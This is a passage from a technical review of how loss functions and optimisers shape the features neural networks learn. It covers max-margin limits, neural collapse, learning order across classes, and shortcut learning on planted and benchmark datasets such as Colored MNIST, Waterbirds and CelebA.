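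$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\log\frac{1}{S} = \frac{\|\nabla S\|^2}{S\log(1/S)} \ge \frac{\|\nabla S\|^2}{\nu} \ge \frac{D^2\nu}{\|\theta\|^2} = \frac{d}{dt}\log\|\theta\|^D$$

The numerator of the smoothed margin grows at least as fast, in proportion, as the denominator. Any part of the gradient that changes the weight vector's direction rather than its length increases the smoothed margin.

Ji and Telgarsky then showed, in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning* (2020), that the weights converge to a single direction. This direction satisfies the first-order conditions of the problem

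$$\min_\theta \tfrac12\|\theta\|^2 \quad \text{subject to } m_n(\theta) \ge 1 \text{ for every } n$$

Under these conditions, the weights are a non-negative combination of the gradients $\nabla m_n(\theta)$ of the examples with the smallest margin. For a linear model, this is enough to make the weights optimal for the margin problem. For a network, the margin problem is usually not convex, and *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (Vardi, Shamir and Srebro, 2021) shows that the limit need not even be a local optimum.

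Training can find different features from those that give the best solution to the margin problem. Suppose a two-layer ReLU network has two hidden neurons and positive output weights, and is trained on the inputs (1, 1/4) and (-1, 1/4), both labelled +1. One neuron starts with weights (0, 1), so it is active on both examples. The other starts at (0, -1), so it outputs zero on both, gets no gradient and never changes. The active neuron grows without changing direction, so the network uses only the second coordinate of each input. Rescaled to a margin of 1, this solution has $\tfrac12\|\theta\|^2 = 4$. The value would be 1.94 if each neuron specialised in one example instead, and even a slight move towards that arrangement would reduce it below 4.

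Vardi and colleagues prove that random starting weights can lead to such endpoints with positive probability. They also prove that fully connected networks without ReLUs always reach the best solution, at any depth. A two-layer ReLU network without shared weights reaches a local optimum if, in the limiting direction, every hidden neuron has a non-zero input on every training example.

Convergence is slow here too. Lyu and Li trained a convolutional network on MNIST images of handwritten digits. After 10,000 epochs at a constant learning rate, its normalised margin was still rising but had only reached about $1.8 \times 10^{-4}$. When they increased the learning rate as the loss fell, the margin reached about $1.2 \times 10^{-3}$ and the training loss dropped below $10^{-800}$, far lower than in any ordinary training run. Longer training made the networks noticeably more robust to small changes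 in the input, on both training and test images. According to Vardi, however, it remains unclear whether the known margin-based generalisation bounds are tight enough to explain how well real networks perform.

### How architecture changes the norm

Linear networks have several layers but no ReLUs, so at any depth they compute a weighted sum $\beta \cdot x$ of the inputs. This helps isolate the effect of architecture. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) shows that the architecture still affects which $\beta$ training selects under the exponential loss.

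Fully connected linear networks reach the same Euclidean max-margin solution as a plain linear model. Ji and Telgarsky prove that each weight matrix in these networks approaches rank one, so each layer ends up passing on a single feature.

In a convolutional network, the hidden layers slide one set of weights, called a filter, across the input. Convolution multiplies frequency components, so with $D$ layers each frequency's coefficient in $\beta$ is a product of $D$ numbers, one per layer. If the product has size $b$, the sum of the squares of these numbers is at least $D\,b^{2/D}$. Keeping the weights small therefore means keeping

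$$\sum_j |\hat\beta_j|^{2/D}$$

small, where $\hat\beta_j$ is the coefficient of frequency $j$. For two layers this is the sum of absolute values, which favours solutions with few frequencies, and deeper networks favour them more strongly.

Suppose that a fully connected network and a two-layer convolutional network are trained with the same loss on a single example, a two-pixel image (3, 1) with label +1. The fully connected network ends up weighting the pixels 3 to 1. The image is the sum of a constant pattern (2, 2) and an alternating pattern (1, -1), and the convolutional network keeps only the constant pattern, which is stronger, so it weights the pixels equally. On a new input (1, -2), the fully connected network predicts +1 and the convolutional network predicts -1.

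These theorems assume that the loss reaches zero and that the weights and gradients converge in direction. They also assume filters as wide as the whole input. Gunasekar and colleagues note that the narrower filters common in practice can change the bias.

### Regression recast as classification

Engineers often turn a regression problem into a classification problem by dividing the target's range into bins and training with cross-entropy. This frequently works better than squared error, even though cross-entropy doesn't account for how far a wrong bin is from the correct one. Stewart, Bach and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Regression as Classification* that this is partly because the two objectives favour different features.

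The features of a two-layer ReLU network are easy to see when it has a single input variable. Each hidden neuron computes a ramp that is zero on one side of a kink and rises steadily on the other, so the positions of the kinks describe what the hidden layer has learned.

Stewart and colleagues compare two optimisation problems that approximate the known implicit biases. The regression problem, for squared error, requires the network to match every target exactly with the smallest total output weights. The classification problem, for cross-entropy, requires the correct bin's score to exceed every other score by at least 1, again with the smallest total output weights. They prove that the regression problem has a solution with kinks only at the two end points of the data and at points where the line through the data changes slope. The classification problem has a solution with kinks at the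 end points and at data points next to a change of bin.

The difference is greatest where the target follows a long sloping line. A regression network needs no kinks to fit the line, but if the line crosses many bins, a classification network needs several, because each bin's score has to rise above the others and then fall below them.

In one experiment, the target function consisted of two large triangles and two small ones, with 250 training points and 50 bins. The regression theorem allows kinks at only 18 of the points, and the classification theorem at 230. Over 30 random starts, the average validation error was 0.046 for the regression networks (on targets between 0 and 1) and 0.012 for the classifiers. Even the worst classifier beat the best regression network. The worst regression network missed the small triangles entirely and had no kinks at their peaks.

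The 18 positions would have been enough for a perfect fit, so the regression networks failed because gradient descent did not find the right kinks. Stewart and colleagues suspect that a solution with so few kinks is hard to reach, but their evidence for this is only experimental. Three-layer networks did not have the problem. The classifiers also differed from the regression networks in more than the loss, with 50 outputs instead of one and 500 hidden neurons instead of 10,000.

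The theory also has a gap, because the regression problem comes from a theorem that requires all training inputs to be perpendicular to each other. With one input variable and a constant term, at most two inputs can meet that requirement.

### Squared error on ReLU networks: two results from 2026

Lai, Wang and colleagues (2026) analyse networks of one or two ReLU neurons in *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent*. Their results require the inputs to be only nearly perpendicular, as random inputs are in high dimensions.

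A single neuron with a positive output weight cannot produce a negative target. Training pushes its output on such an example down to zero, after which the example has no gradient and stops influencing the weights unless it becomes active again. The neuron fits the positive targets. Lai and colleagues prove that its final weights lie close to the minimum-norm solution, at a distance of order

$$\sqrt{n \Big/ \textstyle\sum_j \lambda_j}$$

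for $n$ examples and feature variances $\lambda_j$. They also prove a lower bound of the same order, so the two solutions really do differ. In the worst case, with inputs chosen to cause trouble, no such description of the limit exists.

The distance is small in absolute terms, but if a fixed share of the targets is positive, the minimum-norm weights have a length of the same order, so the theorem doesn't show that the distance is small relative to the weights. The theorem also requires extremely high dimensions. With equal variances and $n$ examples, the number of features must exceed a large constant times $n^2$, so 1,000 examples would need well over a million features.

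Liang, Jacobs and Montúfar (2026), in *Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks*, study two-layer networks of unlimited width. They add random noise to each training step and a penalty on large weights (weight decay). As the noise tends to zero, the hidden neurons of the fully trained network line up along a finite number of directions, so infinitely many neurons compute only finitely many distinct features, up to scale. There are at most $2P - 1$ directions, where $P$ is the number of ways a hyperplane can label the training inputs.

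For ten points in general position in a plane, $P$ is 92, so the bound is 183 directions. The bound is far less informative for high-dimensional data. With at least as many input dimensions as examples, a hyperplane can typically produce every possible labelling, so 100 examples give a bound of about $10^{30}$. The theorem also doesn't isolate the effect of squared error alone, because weight decay is an explicit penalty.

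### Neural collapse

Image classifiers often approach a state called neural collapse if training continues long after they have fitted the training set. In the last hidden layer, the features of all training examples in a class converge to a single vector, which removes everything that distinguishes one training image of a cat from another. Measured from their common mean, the $K$ class vectors have equal lengths, and the cosine between any two is $-1/(K-1)$. With four classes, for example, the vectors point to the corners of a regular tetrahedron. The weights of the final layer line up with these vectors.

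Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Diagonalizing the Softmax*, prove that gradient flow on cross-entropy reaches neural collapse in a simplified model. The model treats each example's last-layer features as free parameters, as if the earlier layers could produce any features. This is equivalent to a two-layer linear network in which every example has its own separate input. Earlier work had shown that training in this model converges to a point satisfying the first-order conditions of a margin problem, and that neural collapse is the problem's best solution. But the problem's saddle points also satisfy those conditions, and nobody had ruled out that training ends at one of them.

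$H$ is the matrix of features, $W$ is the matrix of final weights and $Z = WH$ is the matrix of logits, with one column per example. The error signal is $\mathrm{softmax}(Z) - Y$, where $Y$ is the target matrix. With squared error it would be $Z - Y$, and a standard method for that case tracks each matrix's singular values, which are the strengths of its separate patterns. If $W$ and $H$ start with patterns that match those of $Y$, the patterns never change, and each strength follows its own simple equation. Softmax normally breaks this separation, because exponentiating the entries of a matrix mixes its patterns.

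Garrod and colleagues get around the problem by building the starting weights from a Hadamard matrix, a square table of +1s and -1s with perpendicular columns. With four classes and one example of each, the logits then have the form

$$Z = \begin{pmatrix} p & q & r & s \\ q & p & s & r \\ r & s & p & q \\ s & r & q & p \end{pmatrix}$$

Every column contains the same four numbers in a different order. Softmax acts on each column separately, so it produces the same four probabilities in the corresponding orders, and the resulting matrix has the same form as $Z$. All matrices of this form share the same patterns, the columns of the Hadamard matrix, so the patterns stay fixed throughout training and only three strengths change.

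Neural collapse corresponds to equal strengths. For a given total strength, the loss is convex in the strengths and lowest when they are equal, so training tends to even them out. Garrod and colleagues prove that one measure of their inequality, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between equal shares of the total and the actual shares, falls throughout training.

Training can still approach collapse indirectly. With eight or more classes, the ordinary squared distance from collapse rises for a long time before it falls from some starting points. A run can also stay near a saddle point for arbitrarily long, because the gradients shrink exponentially as the logits grow. Starting from small random weights appears to avoid this, since the first phase of training moves the logits towards the collapsed arrangement.

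In this model, the choice between cross-entropy and squared error affects the course of training much more than the end result. With squared error and positive starting strengths, $Z$ converges to $Y$, whose strengths are all equal. The class vectors end up perpendicular, and subtracting their mean gives the same arrangement as under cross-entropy. Class separation does differ between losses in real networks, but this model is poorly suited to explaining why because it allows any features for any example.

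### Which classes a model learns first

The theorems about limits do not determine what a model has learned by the time training stops. Tsiolis, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SGD in Multiclass Logistic Regression*, answer this question for a linear model with softmax and $K$ classes. Each class has a characteristic input vector, perpendicular to those of the other classes, and makes up a fraction $\pi$ of the data. The weights start at zero, so the model initially gives every class a probability of $1/K$.

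Let $p$ be the probability that the model gives to the correct class. Without noise, and leaving out factors close to 1, it grows as follows:

$$\text{cross-entropy:} \quad \dot p = \pi\, p\,(1-p)^2$$

$$\text{squared error after softmax:} \quad \dot p = \pi\, p^2(1-p)^3$$

The second equation has the extra factor $p(1-p)$, which also appears when squared error follows a sigmoid. This factor slows learning most at the start, when $p$ is only $1/K$. Under cross-entropy, $p$ initially grows exponentially at rate $\pi$, so the model learns the class in about $(\log K)/\pi$ time. With the extra factor, $p$ initially grows at a rate proportional to $p^2$, and learning takes about $K/\pi$.

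Squared error on the raw outputs has no slow start, because the outputs don't have to compete for a fixed total of 1. The correct output approaches its target exponentially from the beginning and needs a time of only about $1/\pi$. For 1,000 classes, the formulas of Tsiolis and colleagues give these times for the correct probability (or raw output) to reach one half, with the squared errors halved:

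| Share of the data | Squared error, raw outputs | Cross-entropy | Squared error after softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 79 | 10,200 |
| 1% | 69 | 790 | 102,000 |
| 0.1% | 690 | 7,900 | 1,020,000 |

With all three losses, the model learns frequent classes first, because a class's share of the data multiplies its whole gradient. The loss affects how many of the rarer classes the model has learned by a given time. At time 10,000, a model trained with cross-entropy has learned every class with more than about 0.08% of the data, while one trained with squared error after softmax has learned only those above 10%. An optimiser like Adam, which enlarges small gradients, would probably narrow this difference. Tsiolis and colleagues caution that squared error on raw outputs isn't directly comparable with the other two losses, because raw outputs aren't probabilities.

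They tested the prediction for cross-entropy on ImageNet, which has 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, after resampling it to make some classes much rarer than others. They trained only a final linear layer on features from an existing network. The model consistently learned frequent classes earlier. The time it needed to learn a class grew roughly as the 1.17th power of the predicted time, so a class ten times rarer took about fifteen times as long, rather than the predicted ten.

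This agreement is closer than the theorem guarantees. If the class shares fall like $1/i^2$, the proof covers all 1,000 classes only when the noise is around $10^{-7}$ of the length of the class vectors, and photographs surely vary far more. The analysis of squared error assumes no noise, and the ImageNet experiment did not test it.

### Assumptions and practice

The theorems rest on quite different idealisations:

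| Result | Network | Data | Starting point | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyu and Li: margins | Homogeneous, any width | Network can fit every label | Any that leads to a low enough loss | Infinite |
| Gunasekar and colleagues: frequencies | Linear, full-width filters | Linearly separable | Almost any, if training converges | Infinite |
| Stewart and colleagues: kinks | Two layers, unlimited width | One input variable | Not applicable | Describes an optimum, not a run |
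| Lai and colleagues: near-minimum norm | One or two ReLU neurons | Far more features than examples | Output weights fixed at +1 or -1 | Until convergence, small steps |
| Liang and colleagues: few directions | Two layers, infinite width | Any finite set | Independent random neurons | Infinite, with vanishing noise |
| Garrod and colleagues: neural collapse | Two linear layers, free features | Equal classes, their number a power of 2 | Hadamard matrix, positive strengths | Infinite |
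| Tsiolis and colleagues: order of learning | One linear layer | Perpendicular classes, little noise | Zero weights | Finite |

Image classifiers come closest to meeting the conditions of the margin and collapse theorems, since they often fit their training labels completely. Language models in pretraining are much further from meeting them. They typically train on each text only a few times, and the same short context recurs with different continuations, so the training loss stays well above zero. Tsiolis and colleagues can predict what a model has learned after a finite time, but the model they analyze has no hidden features. The theorems that describe hidden features concern optima or the end of very long training, and real runs usually stop much earlier.

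## Experiments with planted features: when cross-entropy learns shortcuts

Theorems about endless training don't establish what a model learns in an ordinary run. Researchers can test this for a particular network if they know which features the data contain, and the surest way to know is to plant them. The usual design gives every training example a stable feature, whose link to the label is the same in every setting, and a shortcut, whose link to the label changes. If researchers reverse the shortcut's link to the label in the test data, the model's accuracy shows which feature it relies on.

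In Colored MNIST, a popular dataset of this kind, the task is to tell whether a handwritten digit is below 5. A quarter of the labels are wrong, so the shape of the digit predicts the label with 75% accuracy. The colour of the digit matches the label on 80 to 90% of the training images but on only 10% of the test images. In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) trained a network on these images with cross-entropy, and it reached 23.7% test accuracy. A network trained the same way on grey images reached 73.0%. Colour predicts the training labels better than shape does, so even an ideal learner with unlimited data would use it.

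Failures are more puzzling when the stable feature always predicts the label and the shortcut only usually does. A model could then bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero using only the stable feature, yet networks trained with cross-entropy often rely on the shortcut anyway. Two explanations attribute this to how cross-entropy treats examples the model already classifies correctly.

### Gradient starvation

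If a network learns one feature quickly, that feature alone soon gives most examples a large margin. Under cross-entropy, those examples contribute little to the gradient, so their other features get little further training. Pezeshki and colleagues call this gradient starvation, a term they take from a 2018 paper.

Suppose 1,000 examples have a stable feature equal to the label and a shortcut that matches the label on 900 of them. At the start of training, every example has an error signal of size 0.5, so the total gradient on the stable feature's weight has size 500. Once the shortcut alone produces outputs of 5 and -5, the 900 matching examples contribute only about 6 to this gradient, while the 100 exceptions, which the model now gets badly wrong, contribute about 99. The total is then about 105, and it will fall further if the model fits the exceptions some other way, such as by memorising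 them.

Pezeshki and colleagues demonstrate the effect with points in a plane that form two interlocking crescents, one per class. At first, no straight line could separate the crescents, and a network with 500 hidden neurons learned a curved boundary that followed their shape. Shifting the points slightly opened a narrow gap between the classes, and the network trained on the shifted points used only the horizontal coordinate. Its training loss was almost zero, but its boundary passed very close to the data. Training longer, using weight decay, dropout or batch normalisation, and switching to Adam all failed to restore the curved boundary.

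Pezeshki and colleagues argue that this is consistent with the theorems in which logistic loss leads to large margins, because those theorems concern the margin in the space of hidden features, which can be large even if the boundary lies close to the data in the input space.

They also prove a version of the effect for very wide networks, whose hidden features hardly change during training. The theorem assumes two classes, a small penalty on the weights, and two features of unequal strength that overlap slightly across examples. Under these conditions, strengthening the stronger feature reduces the trained model's response to the weaker one. Because the proof treats the hidden features as fixed, it covers how much a model uses a feature but not whether the hidden layers learn to detect it.

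Their remedy, spectral decoupling, replaces the penalty on the weights with a penalty on the squared outputs:

$$\sum_n \left[\log(1+e^{-m_n}) + \frac{\lambda}{2} f(x_n)^2\right]$$

With labels of +1 and -1, $f(x_n)^2$ is the same as $m_n^2$. The loss on an example is therefore lowest where $1/(1+e^{m}) = \lambda m$, which for $\lambda = 0.1$ is a margin of about 1.6. Beyond that point, increasing the margin raises the penalty by more than it lowers the cross-entropy. The model cannot keep lowering its loss by relying more heavily on a feature it has already learned, which favors learning a new one.

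On Colored MNIST, the penalty raised test accuracy from 23.7% to 68.4%, although Pezeshki and colleagues tuned it on the test environment, as is customary for this dataset. The network still learned the colour shortcut. When they removed the digits and left only the reversed colours, its accuracy was 9.4%, the same as with plain cross-entropy. But it was much less confident about colour, so the digit's shape could outweigh the colour when both were present.

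### The margin account

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, blame the max-margin solution itself. They study a linear model, which cannot change its features, on inputs of the form

$$x = (10z,\; y,\; \delta_1, \dots, \delta_{298})$$

The label $y$ is +1 or -1 and is also one of the inputs, so this stable feature always matches the label. The shortcut $z$ equals the label 90% of the time in training and 10% of the time in testing. It is multiplied by 10 in the input, which makes it easier to learn. The other 298 inputs are random noise.

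After 50,000 passes through 1,000 training examples with logistic loss, the model classified every training example correctly, with a loss of around $10^{-9}$, but its test accuracy was below 40%. It classified about 90% of new examples correctly when the shortcut matched the label, and about 30% when the shortcut did not.

Their first theorem states that the max-margin solution relies more on the shortcut than on the stable feature if the shortcut is large, the exceptions are few and the noise has many dimensions. This is because the max-margin solution keeps the weights small. Reaching a margin of 1 requires a weight of 1 on the stable feature alone, but only $1/B$ on a shortcut scaled up by a factor $B$. With that weight, however, the shortcut gives each of the $k$ exceptions a margin of -1.

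The model can correct these exceptions by memorising their noise. For $d$ dimensions, the proof multiplies each exception's noise vector by its label, adds up the results and uses $2/d$ times the sum as the noise weights. This raises an exception's margin by about 2, because the sum contains that example's own noise vector, whose squared length is about $d$. Other examples change only by random amounts of typical size $2\sqrt{k/d}$. The squared length of all the weights together is then about

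$$\frac{1}{B^2} + \frac{4k}{d}$$

compared with 1 for the stable feature alone. If $B$ is large and $d$ is much larger than $k$, the combination of shortcut and noise is far shorter. The rest of the proof shows that any solution that relies more on the stable feature is longer. Noise is essential here. As Puli and colleagues point out, an earlier analysis concluded that cross-entropy learns only the stable feature because it assumed data without noise.

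Puli and colleagues' theorem does not cover their own experiment. With about 100 exceptions and 300 dimensions, $4k/d$ is 1.33, so the solution built in the proof is longer than the stable feature alone. The constants in the proof would require more than four billion dimensions for 100 exceptions. Puli and colleagues also stress that a model can fail in this way even with fewer parameters than training examples, but in that case their proof covers only shortcuts that fail less often than about once in 100 million examples.

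Slow convergence could explain the result instead. After a first gradient step from zero, the shortcut has 80 times as much influence on the output as the stable feature, and training has to undo that lead. Puli and colleagues argue that the tiny final loss rules out an optimisation failure, but the direction of the weights can converge much more slowly than the loss, as it did in the two-example dataset. The outcome also depends on the number of dimensions. In a run with 200 dimensions, the model partly used the shortcut but still classified every test example correctly.

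### Losses that favour equal margins

The second theorem shows that if there are fewer dimensions than examples, only weights that use the stable feature alone give every training example the same positive margin. Any weight on the shortcut raises the margin of the matching examples and lowers that of the exceptions. The noise weights would have to cancel this difference exactly on every example, which is almost never possible with random noise in so few dimensions.

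Puli and colleagues therefore propose losses that rise again once the margin passes some value, which draws all the margins towards it. One of the four is spectral decoupling, which they write without the factor of one half:

| Change to the logistic loss | Margin with the lowest loss |
|---|---|
| Multiply the margin by $1-\mathrm{sigmoid}(m/T)$ first | $1.28\,T$ |
| Mirror the loss beyond a threshold $u$ | $u$ |
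| Add $\lambda \log(1+f^2)$ | 2.6 for $\lambda = 0.1$ |
| Add $\lambda f^2$ (spectral decoupling) | 1.2 for $\lambda = 0.1$ |

On the planted data, these losses brought test accuracy to about 100% within 5,000 passes. They did the same for a two-layer network that stayed below 50% with cross-entropy. An ordinary penalty on the weights helped much less. In a version with 800 dimensions, the best penalty raised accuracy only to about 50%, and stronger penalties lowered it, probably because a tight limit on the weights favours the feature with the largest values.

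Squared error with targets of +1 and -1 also belongs to this family, so by the second theorem it would select the stable feature here. Pezeshki and colleagues similarly conjecture that squared error avoids gradient starvation. The guarantee no longer holds when a model has more parameters than examples, as most neural networks do, because many solutions then have equal margins and some use the shortcut.

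### Whether the two accounts conflict

Puli and colleagues argue that the theory of gradient starvation cannot explain why spectral decoupling works on their data. The starvation theorem requires any two training examples to be nearly perpendicular, but in the planted dataset, two examples with the same label and the same shortcut have an inner product of 101 plus noise. A model trained with spectral decoupling still reaches perfect test accuracy, and the equal-margin theorem explains why.

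The objection is valid for the theorem, but it doesn't affect the informal mechanism. Error signals shrink as margins grow whether or not the examples are perpendicular, and the calculation with 1,000 examples above didn't assume that they were. The accounts also agree about the remedy more than the dispute suggests. If the model can adjust each output independently, the analysis by Pezeshki and colleagues gives an equal-margin solution, in which every example ends at the margin $m$ where $1/(1+e^m) = \lambda m$.

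A clearer difference is whether more training could help. If the stable feature only receives too little gradient, a model might still learn it after enough steps, but if the max-margin solution uses the shortcut, more training cannot help. For the linear dataset, one could check whether it does by computing that solution with a standard solver, which is quick for 1,000 examples.

### Photographs and online comments

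Puli and colleagues also tested their losses on three common benchmarks. In Waterbirds, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the shortcut is the background. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, and the shortcut is gender. In CivilComments, the task is to detect toxic online comments, and the shortcut is the mention of a demographic group. The usual measure is worst-group accuracy, which is the model's accuracy on the combination of label and shortcut where it does worst.

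They fine-tuned pretrained networks and compared the new losses with cross-entropy and two methods that train a second model to correct the first. Just Train Twice gives extra weight to the first model's mistakes. Correct-n-Contrast pushes examples with the same label towards similar hidden features. The figures are worst-group accuracies in per cent:

| | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
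| Cross-entropy | 70.8 | 72.8 | 60.1 |
| Just Train Twice | 71.7 | 75.2 | 69.9 |
| Correct-n-Contrast | 68.0 | 81.1 | 68.8 |
| Four equal-margin losses | 75.9 to 80.5 | 79.4 to 82.8 | 67.8 to 69.9 |
| Cross-entropy, tuned without group labels | 69.1 | 57.5 | 60.7 |
| Four equal-margin losses, tuned without group labels | 74.5 to 78.7 | 70.3 to 76.7 | 65.6 to 67.8 |

Every new loss beat cross-entropy on every dataset. The advantage on CelebA was larger in the last two rows, where the researchers chose the settings without knowing which validation examples contained the shortcut, as often happens in practice.

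But each figure is an average over only two random seeds, and the standard deviation for cross-entropy on CelebA was 9.4 points. Tuning the learning rate and weight decay alone changed that model's worst-group accuracy by more than 20 points. Only two of the eight combinations gave more than 60%, while each new loss stayed above 70% for all eight. Puli and colleagues suggest that a high learning rate and strong weight decay keep the margins from growing, which is roughly what the new losses do. Consistent with this, the best cross-entropy run had similar losses on matching examples and exceptions.

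The comparison also gave the new losses more room for tuning. On the image datasets, spectral decoupling had 12 additional settings for each of the eight combinations. Some of these settings treat the two classes differently, which matters because more than three quarters of the examples in each dataset belong to one class. In CelebA, where the smallest group is blond men, a setting that favours the whole blond class could raise accuracy on that group without making the model rely less on gender. Some of the gain may therefore come from correcting the class imbalance.

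Pezeshki and colleagues had earlier reported a much larger effect on CelebA. Averaged over ten runs, their worst-group accuracy was 40.4% with cross-entropy and 83.2% with spectral decoupling, though average accuracy fell by three points. Puli and colleagues obtained a similar 81.4% with the same penalty, but their cross-entropy baseline was much better, so the gain was about 9 points instead of 43.

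### The role of the optimiser

Neural networks tend to learn simple features first and sometimes use only those, a tendency known as simplicity bias. According to Paren's *Sometimes less is more* (2026), Shah and colleagues found in 2020 that a network may rely on the simplest feature alone even if another predicts the label better. Puli and colleagues distinguish this from their own account because their two planted features are equally simple in form and differ only in scale.

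Some of this bias exists without cross-entropy. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) analyses two-layer ReLU networks trained with the loss $-m$, whose error signal has the same size at every margin. Confident examples therefore keep their full influence, and gradient starvation cannot occur. The data has one negative cluster and two positive clusters, arranged so that the best boundary is bent. Gradient descent still aligns every neuron with a single coordinate and produces a straight boundary, whereas sign descent, a simplified form of Adam, learns to use both coordinates. This difference must come from the optimiser, since the loss is the same. In similar experiments with finite data and logistic loss, the two optimisers differed by less than one percentage point in test accuracy.

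The effect was larger on a planted dataset called Dominoes. Each image shows a handwritten 0 or 1 above a photograph of a car or a truck. The vehicle always determines the label, and the digit matches it 95% of the time. With cross-entropy, Vasudeva and colleagues measured the following worst-group accuracies:

| Test | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Original images | 0.8% | 14.2% |
| Digit blacked out | 1.7% | 20.6% |
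| Original images, final layer retrained on balanced data | 71.0% | 84.7% |

Both models failed badly in normal use, but retraining only the final layer raised their accuracy above 70%. Their hidden layers must therefore already have contained a good deal of information about the vehicles. This shows that a model can have learned much more than its predictions reveal.

On Waterbirds and CelebA, Adam's advantage over SGD in worst-group accuracy was 1.5 and 0.6 points, less than the variation between runs. The advantage was 13 points on MultiNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, and 26 points on CivilComments. SGD's average accuracy on CivilComments was also 11 points lower, so SGD probably trained the language model poorly in general.

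These results make the benchmark gains of the new losses harder to interpret. Vasudeva and colleagues reached 69.6% worst-group accuracy on CivilComments with Adam and plain cross-entropy, about as high as the best equal-margin loss in Puli and colleagues' experiments. The comparison is rough because the training settings differed and the group definitions may have too. Even so, the two teams' cross-entropy results differ by 9.5 points, as much as the difference attributed to the loss.

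### When SGD's bias helps

Simplicity bias is harmful only if the simpler feature is the shortcut. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, planted a shortcut whose strength they could vary. They added one bright pixel to each handwritten digit in the training set, at a position that identified the digit. Either the shape or the pixel was enough to classify every training image correctly. They then trained convolutional networks with cross-entropy, using SGD or Muon, and tested them on digits without the pixel.

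When the pixel was faint, the SGD network reached a higher peak accuracy than the Muon network, and it also outperformed one trained with Adam. The SGD network relied on the digit's shape for a long time before the pixel had much influence, whereas the Muon network used both early on. When the pixel was bright, Muon did better than SGD.

Dragutinović and colleagues base their explanation on two-layer linear networks with squared error. Starting from small weights, gradient descent learns the patterns in the data one at a time, and a pattern of strength $s$ takes time proportional to $1/s$. An idealised version of Muon learns all of them at the same speed. Gradient descent therefore passes through a stage in which the model uses only the strongest pattern, which helps if that pattern is the stable one. But the model benefits only if training stops at the right moment. The peak accuracies come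 from a test set without the shortcut, which an engineer unaware of the shortcut would not have.

In another experiment, SGD's advantage lasted until the end of training. A linear network received four numbers in one of seven input codes and had to translate them through one of seven separate output layers. It saw only 14 of the 49 possible pairings of code and output layer in training. SGD and idealised Muon both brought the same squared-error loss almost to zero. The network trained with SGD gave correct answers for all 49 pairings because it had learned one representation that they all shared. The network trained with idealised Muon memorised the 14 training pairings and failed on most of the others.

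Pezeshki and colleagues similarly point out that ignoring weaker features, as happens in gradient starvation, can protect a model from overfitting if the dominant feature is still reliable in the test data.

### The amount of data

More data can move a model away from a shortcut or towards one. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain this by treating learning as data compression. To send someone the labels of $N$ examples, one could first send a model and then correct its errors. The total cost in bits is

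$$L(p) + N \times \text{average cross-entropy of } p$$

where $L(p)$ is the length of the description of model $p$. A complex model is worthwhile only if there are enough examples to repay its longer description. If a shape detector takes 1,000 bits more to describe than a colour detector but saves 0.1 bits per example, it becomes the cheaper choice at 10,000 examples.

Marty and colleagues tested this on images of coloured digits, each with a watermark. In one version, colour was simple but less reliable than shape, and networks switched from using colour to using shape as the training set grew. In another, the watermark was more predictive than shape but harder to learn, because the network had to memorise many patterns. With more data, networks switched from shape, the stable feature, to the unreliable watermark. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

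The prediction depends partly on the networks' own behaviour. The researchers had no practical way to compute a model's shortest description, so they estimated it from how many examples a network needs to learn each feature separately. The result shows that how quickly a network learns each feature separately predicts which one it will use when both are present. This is useful, but it doesn't establish that networks compress data optimally. In this theory, cross-entropy determines how much each gain in accuracy counts, but the optimiser is left out.

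Data can also affect the result by slowing training. Paren planted features called parities, in which the label depends on whether an unknown half of a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. With a fixed number of training steps, transformers given more distinct examples sometimes ended up less accurate, even on the training data. The problem shrank when training steps increased in proportion to the data. Simpler networks without attention did better on long parities, while transformers were less sensitive to wrong labels. The transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and used different regularisation, so architecture alone may not explain the difference.

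These experiments suggest that cross-entropy is only partly responsible for shortcut learning. On the linear dataset of Puli and colleagues, changing only the loss stopped the model from relying on the shortcut. But with cross-entropy held fixed, changing the optimiser, the amount of data or the strength of the planted shortcut could reverse which feature a network preferred. Measuring how much the loss and each of these factors contribute would require varying them together and tuning every combination equally well.

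### From planted to natural features

Researchers choose the strength of a planted feature, but they can't easily measure the strength of a natural one. In the linear dataset, the factor of 10 ensures that the model learns the shortcut first, but we can't tell from a photograph whether the background has a factor of 10 or 0.1 relative to the bird. Simplicity is just as hard to measure. Paren lists several competing definitions, including the number of straight pieces in the decision boundary, the number of parameters a model needs, and how easily one can read the feature from an untrained network. Many researchers instead refer to a feature's availability, meaning how easily a network learns to use it. If we can measure availability only by training a network, we can't use it to predict what the network will learn.

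Planted features are also more separate than natural ones. A network can ignore a coloured pixel without losing other information, whereas the shape, texture and colour of a real bird overlap and are each partly informative. Marty and colleagues acknowledge that their theory assumes separate features, and that with natural data a model may blend several features rather than switch from one to another. Even in their own experiments, the networks switched gradually, while the theory predicts a sudden change.

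Real labels rarely follow one feature perfectly. When Puli and colleagues balanced the groups in CelebA so that gender no longer predicted hair colour, worst-group accuracy was still only 89%. They looked at the errors and found many blond people labelled "not blond". No hair feature can predict such labels perfectly, so their theorems do not strictly apply, although the new losses still helped.

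Methods developed on planted shortcuts may also not work on larger tasks. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) reports overcoming shortcuts in simple settings by making networks learn more varied features. In language modelling, however, several ways of encouraging variety within a group of networks did no better than combining independently trained networks.

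Researchers can reverse a shortcut only if someone has identified it. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA measures a model's reliance on gender because researchers labelled the photographs by gender. It would not measure reliance on lighting, camera type or anything else that nobody labelled, and a loss that reduces reliance on gender could leave reliance on those other features unchanged.

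## Changing only the loss on standard benchmarks

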